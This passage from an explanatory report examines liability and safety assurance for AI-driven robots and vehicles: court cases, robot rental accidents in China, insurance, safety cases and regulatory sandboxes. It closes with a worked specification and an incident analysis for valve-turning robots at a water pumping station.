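In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. Three state attorneys general have asked the appeal court to cancel the award, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce punitive damages from $200 million to just under $130 million. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

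Whatever the appeal court decides, the jury could find both that McGee had behaved recklessly and that Tesla had made his recklessness more dangerous. In the Tempe criminal case, by contrast, only the safety operator was convicted.

### When the rental firm pays

Most robot accidents never reach a jury. In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing on a stage in a shopping mall in Linyi, in eastern China. Staff had put up a cordon and repeatedly told people to keep back, but some children climbed over it to touch the robots, and one robot's leg hit a boy during a martial arts routine. *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (赵, 2026), a report for the newspaper Legal Daily, quotes Liu Xiaocheng of the rental firm as saying that the robot could not break off the routine promptly once it had received the command. The firm paid all the boy's medical and nutrition costs.

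Nobody had to establish who was at fault. The maker had built a robot that could not stop mid-routine, the rental firm had brought it to a mall full of children, the cordon had not kept the children out, and their parents had not held them back. Liu said the firm's contracts cover payment and the length of the show but rarely assign responsibility for accidents. He added that rental firms usually pay for everything because they want to avoid disputes and keep their customers.

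This custom works less well when the cause is unclear or the customer is also at fault. At a restaurant opening in Hangzhou in December 2025, a robot tipped over on a red carpet and smashed a drinks machine. The organiser blamed the operator, while the rental firm said it had asked for level ground. Their contract did not cover the case, and each side bore its own loss.

A court can divide the cost more carefully. In March 2024 a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou knocked down a running child under four and cut the child's brow. The restaurant said its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child. According to People's Daily, the court found that the restaurant had not proved it took adequate care and that the child's guardian was also at fault. It ordered the restaurant to pay half the loss. The family had sought little more than 10,000 yuan (about US$1,400), and few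 people would sue for that amount if they also had to hire a robotics expert.

After a car accident in China, the traffic police issue a document that divides responsibility. Robot accidents usually lack a trusted third party like the police, according to the lawyer Luo Sikai (胡, *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, 2026). When a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the mouth, the dispute lasted more than nine months and ended in a private settlement.

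### Insuring a robot without a history

Insurers are starting to take on some of this risk. On 17 April 2026, the state-owned insurer PICC paid what 赵 describes as China's first insurance claim for an embodied AI robot. PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan for damage to a rented robot that had fallen over, so the claim did not test how insurance would work for an injured person.

Some insurance policies cover injuries caused by robots. *Робот ошибся — кто заплатит* (2026), from the Russian business news agency Prime, reports that the Chinese insurer CPIC launched a policy in September 2025 that covers both the robot and harm to third parties, and that Ping An includes the premium in a robot's lease payments. But many rental firms do not know how to buy such cover, and an insurance employee told 胡 that her company negotiates most terms because it has no clear standard.

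The underlying problem is a lack of data. If insurers have watched 1,000 robots for a year without a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per robot per year, at 95% confidence. At a million yuan per injury, the expected cost per robot could be from almost nothing to about 3,000 yuan a year. Makers may not want to share the data that would narrow this range, and each new generation of robots makes the old figures less relevant.

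Insurance works best when accidents are independent, so that premiums from many customers pay for the losses of a few. A faulty update could make a thousand robots fail in the same week. An insurer could limit its exposure by capping the number of robots it covers that run the same software.

### What a payment leaves open

No-fault compensation helps the injured person. Since 1974, New Zealand has had a public scheme that pays for accidental injuries regardless of who caused them and, in return, bars most claims for compensation in court. Under such a scheme, the technician would not need the robot's logs to get treatment and compensation for lost wages.

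Payment from a fund closes the responsibility gap completely if the worry is that victims of a learning machine will go unpaid. It does not resolve Sparrow's worry that nobody would be answerable for a death, because the fund has no connection to the decision. But if nobody was to blame, there may be no further responsibility to assign, and a fair payment could be all that anyone owes.

A payment can end the search for the cause before anyone knows which kind of case it was. A family that has accepted a confidential settlement has little reason to demand the logs, and the company has even less reason to disclose them. The gaps in moral and public accountability that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe may then widen. A regulator can prevent this by requiring an investigation whether or not anyone has paid.

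Payment can also encourage prevention if the cost falls on someone who can prevent the next accident. The rental firm in Linyi could put up a stronger barrier or choose another robot, but it probably couldn't reprogram the robot to stop partway through its routine. An insurer could refuse to cover performing robots that can't do this, or recover its money from the maker if the missing function counts as a defect. If the insurer only adds a few hundred yuan to the rental firm's premium, the robot will keep performing the same kick in other malls.

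## A worked specification for one robot

An insurer can more easily refuse to cover an unsafe robot if somebody has written down what the robot may do, how to check it and who is responsible for each part. Two existing tools help with this. A safety case explains why a machine is safe enough to use, and a responsibility model records who must do what to keep it safe.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

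A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also helps to record what would prove the argument wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which sets out a safety case for an AI coding agent, calls anything that can undo a claim a defeater. For the pumping-station robot, one small part of a safety case might look like this:

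- Claim: the robot will not close a valve against a running pump.
- Argument: every command to the arm passes through a lock that reads the pump's status, whatever the AI model has decided.
- Evidence: the integrator sent 2,995 closing commands while the pump was running, and the arm never moved.
- Defeater: the pump could start after the arm has begun to turn the valve.

The lock checks the pump at one moment, but the arm needs four seconds to close the valve, and an automatic pump could start during that time. No number of trials with the pump already running would reveal this. The integrator could fix it by making the lock also hold the pump off until the arm lets go. Unlike a list of passed tests, looking for defeaters directs attention to accidents that the tests missed.

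UL's standard UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies safety cases to self-driving vehicles. It assumes that they operate without human supervision, so it is a poor fit for a supervised robot. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, allows for a person who monitors the machine and steps in, provided that the developers define who does what.

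Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life. They divide it into a claim about operation within the approved limits and another about operation outside them. For operation within the limits, developers have to identify hazardous scenarios, each combining a situation, the state of the surroundings and a decision by the machine. One example is "Inspecting the pump hall, with condensation on the floor and the pump running, the robot decides to close the valve". Developers must also argue that they have found enough of these scenarios and described the surroundings in enough detail. For example, an office robot's limits might mention doors but not that some are translucent, and a laser sensor may fail to detect those.

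Hawkins and colleagues also describe a reduced operating domain, tighter limits that apply after something fails. A shuttle bus that loses its long-range sensors could drive slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones. Developers can instead restrict what the machine does. An insulin pump that loses its data link could be barred from changing the dose until the link returns or a clinician acts.

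The guidance does not cover safety management after a system enters service, groups of collaborating machines, or legal and ethical questions. It also assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. Hawkins and colleagues show how hard this is by citing a UK Law Commission consultation on self-driving cars, which offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents, and anything safer than the average driver. None won a majority. The water company would have to agree its own standard with its regulator before any pass mark was meaningful.

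### The nuclear glovebox

In 2023 two British nuclear regulators, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, ran a sandbox on a similar problem. In this kind of exercise, regulators and companies examine a proposed technology together before anyone seeks approval to use it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) calls the 2023 sandbox the first in nuclear regulation worldwide.

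One of the two proposals was to use robotic arms in a glovebox, a sealed container in which technicians normally handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes two versions. In one, a person would move the arms remotely while the AI pushed back against dangerous movements. In the other, the AI would carry out the task while a person supervised from elsewhere. The safety consultancy Adelard drafted parts of a mock safety case, and regulators, nuclear companies and other specialists looked for its weak points. The findings are expert judgements about a hypothetical robot, and the regulators stress that they are not formal regulatory positions.

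Reliability was one of the hardest problems. The group did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on the AI component, and feared that such figures could encourage the wrong behaviour. Where a failure would be serious, the regulators' report recommends assuming that the AI will fail and designing the rest of the system to cope. For an autonomous glovebox, the main change would be a container strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. After an AI failure, the system should put itself in a safe state and leave the operator "sufficient time" to decide what to do, but the report does not specify how long that is.

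This advice is compatible with the 2,995 trials of the arm lock, because the lock contains no AI. The trials show that even if the model requested the wrong valve every time, the lock would very probably block the request while the pump was running. They didn't measure how often the model mistakes condensation for a leak. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), a workshop report, similarly recommends that the safety case for a nuclear robot limit its claims to the autonomous parts and use proven technology alongside them.

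Worn motors, different lighting or slightly different training data could also change how the robot behaved, so results from a factory test might not hold at the site. The group recommended locking the algorithms and controlling every modification. It also found that there may be too little established good practice for inspecting and maintaining AI systems.

A stronger container is easiest to include in a new design. In July 2025, engineers fitted and operated a robotic arm inside an active glovebox at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, according to AtkinsRéalis' *RrOBO* (2025). The site has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some of them 60 years old, and the arm has to work with the existing container. The water company has much the same constraint with its old pipe joints.

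A later sandbox, described in ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), was more open to numerical targets. It examined AI that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The target was the industry's existing standard of finding 90% of serious defects, demonstrated at 95% confidence, which 29 successes in a row would meet. But the weld model does one task, doesn't change after training, and produces answers that a radiographer can check against the image. A model that decides where a robot walks and which valve it requests permission to turn is much harder to test this way.

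ONR also points out that a nuclear operator may pass some governance work to its suppliers but keeps legal accountability. This is a good rule for the water company to adopt, whatever the law requires of it.

### Who is responsible, and in which sense

A sound safety case can still fail if nobody does the work it relies on. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to record that work. The writer starts with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and specifies the actor, the occurrence and the sense of "responsible". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, although an AI system can have only tasks, not duties. The sense can be causal, legal, moral or role-based.

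They also set criteria for giving someone a role. The role should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. In the earlier valve example, making the supervisor responsible for preventing the burst would fail the achievability criterion.

Their main example is an invented ship under remote control. The operator ashore sees a collision coming, but the link fails before they can send a command. The ship switches to autonomous control. Salt covers its camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly, so its software can't identify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send the command, because sending it was impossible. But the operator might have been able to warn the other crew, and the owner could have foreseen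 what dirty cameras would do. For a water company, the example suggests giving supervisors another way to warn people when the radio fails, such as a loudspeaker on a separate line.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into diagrams that link people to their tasks and to the things they rely on, such as a warning or a set of training data. A team then uses a list of prompts to check whether each task in the diagram could be missing, late, insufficient, incorrect, duplicated, given to the wrong person or given to someone with too much to do. Applied to the Tempe crash, the method marks the car's collision warning as late and Uber's risk analysis as insufficient, and shows how both increased the burden on Vasquez.

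Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew how that accident happened and that judgements about accountability may be highly subjective. The prompts are most useful before an accident, when a team that finds a missing task can assign it to someone.

### The specification

The two tables below combine these tools into the kind of operational terms that Sharma and Pursiainen call for. They are an illustration written for this reference, not an adopted standard, and no regulator has approved them. The numbers are invented or come from the earlier examples. Both tables build on the permission table, so anything it forbids remains forbidden.

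The first table covers what the robot may do and how a person can intervene.

| Situation | Permitted autonomy | Harm and time available | What the supervisor sees | Available command | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine walking | Mapped routes, up to 1.2 m/s; stops by itself when a person is 2.5 m away | Collision in about 0.9 seconds, too fast for a supervisor | Live video with a running clock; position on a map | Stop, or go to a bay; stop button on the robot | Seated in a marked bay, arm folded, motors off |
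| Turning a valve | None without approval for one valve and one direction, which expires after 30 seconds; the lock requires the pump to be off and holds it off until the arm lets go | Burst joint 20 seconds after the arm moves; a supervisor needs 25 | Valve number, direction, camera image, pump status and its age | Approve or reject; stop the arm | Valve untouched, or fully turned with the pump off |
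| Loss of radio contact | Halts, lets go of any valve, then walks to the nearest bay; may close valve 14 under the written flood rule | Blocked exit or unreported leak, within minutes | "Link lost", last position and time; fixed station cameras | None by radio; loudspeaker on a separate line; stop button on the robot | Seated in a bay for up to 24 hours |
| Station-wide power failure, all eight robots | Lets go of any valve; walks to its own bay at 0.6 m/s with its lamp on, or sits down where it is if it is lost | Pump restarts against a half-turned valve, leaving 20 seconds; the last robot may wait 21 minutes for help | Calls ranked by urgency; position of every valve a robot was turning | Confirm valve positions, which allows the pumps to restart | Pumps off; each robot in its bay, or seated clear of exits where it can stay for 30 minutes |

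The second table covers how an inspector can check each row, who is accountable for it and what evidence remains. All the named roles are at the water company.

| Situation | Measured test and pass mark | Named role that answers | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine walking | A dummy approaches at 1.6 m/s 299 times, on a wet floor and with a low battery; the robot is always still before contact | Operations manager, for routes and speeds | Speed, distance to people, every stop |
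| Turning a valve | 2,995 commands with the pump running or its status out of date, and no arm movement; 299 attempts to start the pump while the arm is turning a valve, and no start; each supervisor rejects 29 fake requests in a row | Valve engineer, for the list and the lock; supervisor, for each approval | Request, reply and name; pump status; arm movement; software versions |
| Loss of radio contact | 59 unannounced cuts, some on stairs; the robot always halts within 1.4 m and reaches a bay within five minutes, with no valve in its grip | Operations manager | Last signal received, route taken, final position |
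| Station-wide power failure, all eight robots | 299 simulated power cuts, and no pump starts before confirmation; three full drills a year, with the valve call answered first and no exit blocked; the 299 repeated after any work on the pump controls | Station manager | Battery-backed log of pump starts, confirmations and changes to settings |

The 2.5 metres in the walking row is the 1.88-metre stopping gap for a wet floor plus a margin. The robot needs the wet-floor gap because its operating limits allow some water on the floor. The 1.4 metres in the radio row is the 0.72 metres the robot walks before it detects the lost signal, plus 0.6 metres to stop on a wet floor, rounded up.

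The pass marks differ because the failures could cause different harms. The arm lock has the strictest test because it protects both a technician and a town's water supply. The radio test shows only 95% reliability, which may be tolerable because a robot that has lost its link can still avoid people by itself. Another company could reasonably choose stricter numbers.

The full drills give the weakest evidence, since three passes are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of only 37%. They are still worth holding because they may reveal problems nobody thought to test for, such as two robots heading for the same doorway. But the pump hold needs its own 299 trials because it prevents a burst.

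The named roles follow the linking principle that responsibility should match control. The supervisor is therefore responsible for approvals, since the valve stays untouched for as long as they need to decide, but not for collisions that happen in less than a second.

### A power cut at ten past two

Suppose the company uses this specification for a year. In October a contractor services the pump controls and sets one pump to restart by itself when power returns, so that water keeps flowing after short outages. The new setting bypasses the hold. The station manager approves the work but doesn't repeat the 299 simulated power cuts.

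One night in November, a robot is closing valve 9. The supervisor has approved the closure and the pump is off. At 02:10 the power fails across the station. The robot lets go of the half-closed valve, walks to its bay and reports the valve's position. The other seven robots also reach their bays. The supervisor answers the call about the valve first, sees that valve 9 is half closed and withholds confirmation.

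Power returns at 02:16 and the pump starts anyway. Pressure builds behind the valve, and 20 seconds later an old joint bursts. Nobody is hurt, but 4,000 homes have no water for nine hours, and a bakery loses €6,000 of bread.

Here is how the people and the machine fare when an investigator checks the log against the tables:

| Actor | Part in the accident | Duty under the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Left the valve half closed | None; it had a task and performed it |
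| Supervisor | None | Met: approved with the pump off, answered the valve call first, withheld confirmation |
| Valve engineer | Put valve 9 on the list | Met: the lock worked while the arm held the valve |
| Contractor | Changed the restart setting | None; its contract may contain one |
| Station manager | Left the bypass undiscovered | Breached: did not repeat the test after work on the pump controls |

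The breach was the failure to run the test. The manager had the authority to order it, a rig that could run it and a month to do it. The manager may not have known about the new setting, but that is a weak excuse because the rule requires a new test after any work on the controls. A rule that applied only to known changes would not have required the test in that case.

Breaching a duty does not automatically make the manager blameworthy or liable. Porter and colleagues treat a role as only one of several conditions for blame or liability. If the company had given the manager three stations to run and refused a request for help, the prompt "overloaded" would point to the people who made those decisions.

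The investigator would also find a fault in the specification, because the robot did what the power-failure row required and this helped cause the burst. The company could instead require the robot to return a half-turned valve to its starting position before letting go, but this would be a mistake if the robot had been closing the valve to stop a real leak.

No row in the tables requires anyone to cover the bakery's €6,000 loss. The station manager answers for the power-failure row, but that only means explaining what happened. The bakery can't claim under the EU's new product liability rules, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for a purely financial loss. The bakery may have to bear the cost unless its own insurance covers that night. The water company could promise a fixed payment for each hour without water, but the four firms would still have to agree on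 how to share the cost.

### Changing one fact

Suppose instead that nothing has gone wrong, and the model supplier offers a new version that is better at recognising leaks. ONR advises companies to assess what a change affects, since not every change requires them to validate the whole system again. The next table shows what would be affected by the new model and, separately, by doubling the supervision ratio to 16 robots at the same station.

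| Situation | New model | 16 robots for one supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Routine walking | Confirm that the stop function is unchanged; repeat the 299 approaches if the robot's gait or speed differs | No new test of the stop function |
| Turning a valve | Confirm that the lock is unchanged; repeat the fake requests | Repeat the fake requests at the new workload |
| Loss of radio contact | Repeat all 59 cuts, because the model chooses the path to the bay | Repeat with 16 robots moving and 16 bays |
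| Station-wide power failure | Repeat a full drill, but not the 299 simulated cuts | Fails before any test |

Supervisors have to go through the fake requests again after a model update because the new version may send requests at different moments or make mistakes that are harder to spot. A supervisor who has learned that the old model confuses condensation with leaks may not recognise the new model's errors.

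An engineer should check that the stop function and the lock are independent of the model. For example, a larger model might drain the battery faster, so the robot would more often have to brake with less charge than it had in the tests. The company would then have to repeat the walking test even though nobody had changed the stop function.

A simple calculation rules out the doubled ratio of 16 robots to one supervisor. If all 16 call for help at once and each call takes three minutes, the last robot waits 45 minutes, but a robot that has sat down outside its bay is only required to be able to stay there for 30. The company would need a second supervisor, shorter calls or robots that can safely wait longer before a lights-off drill would be worth running.
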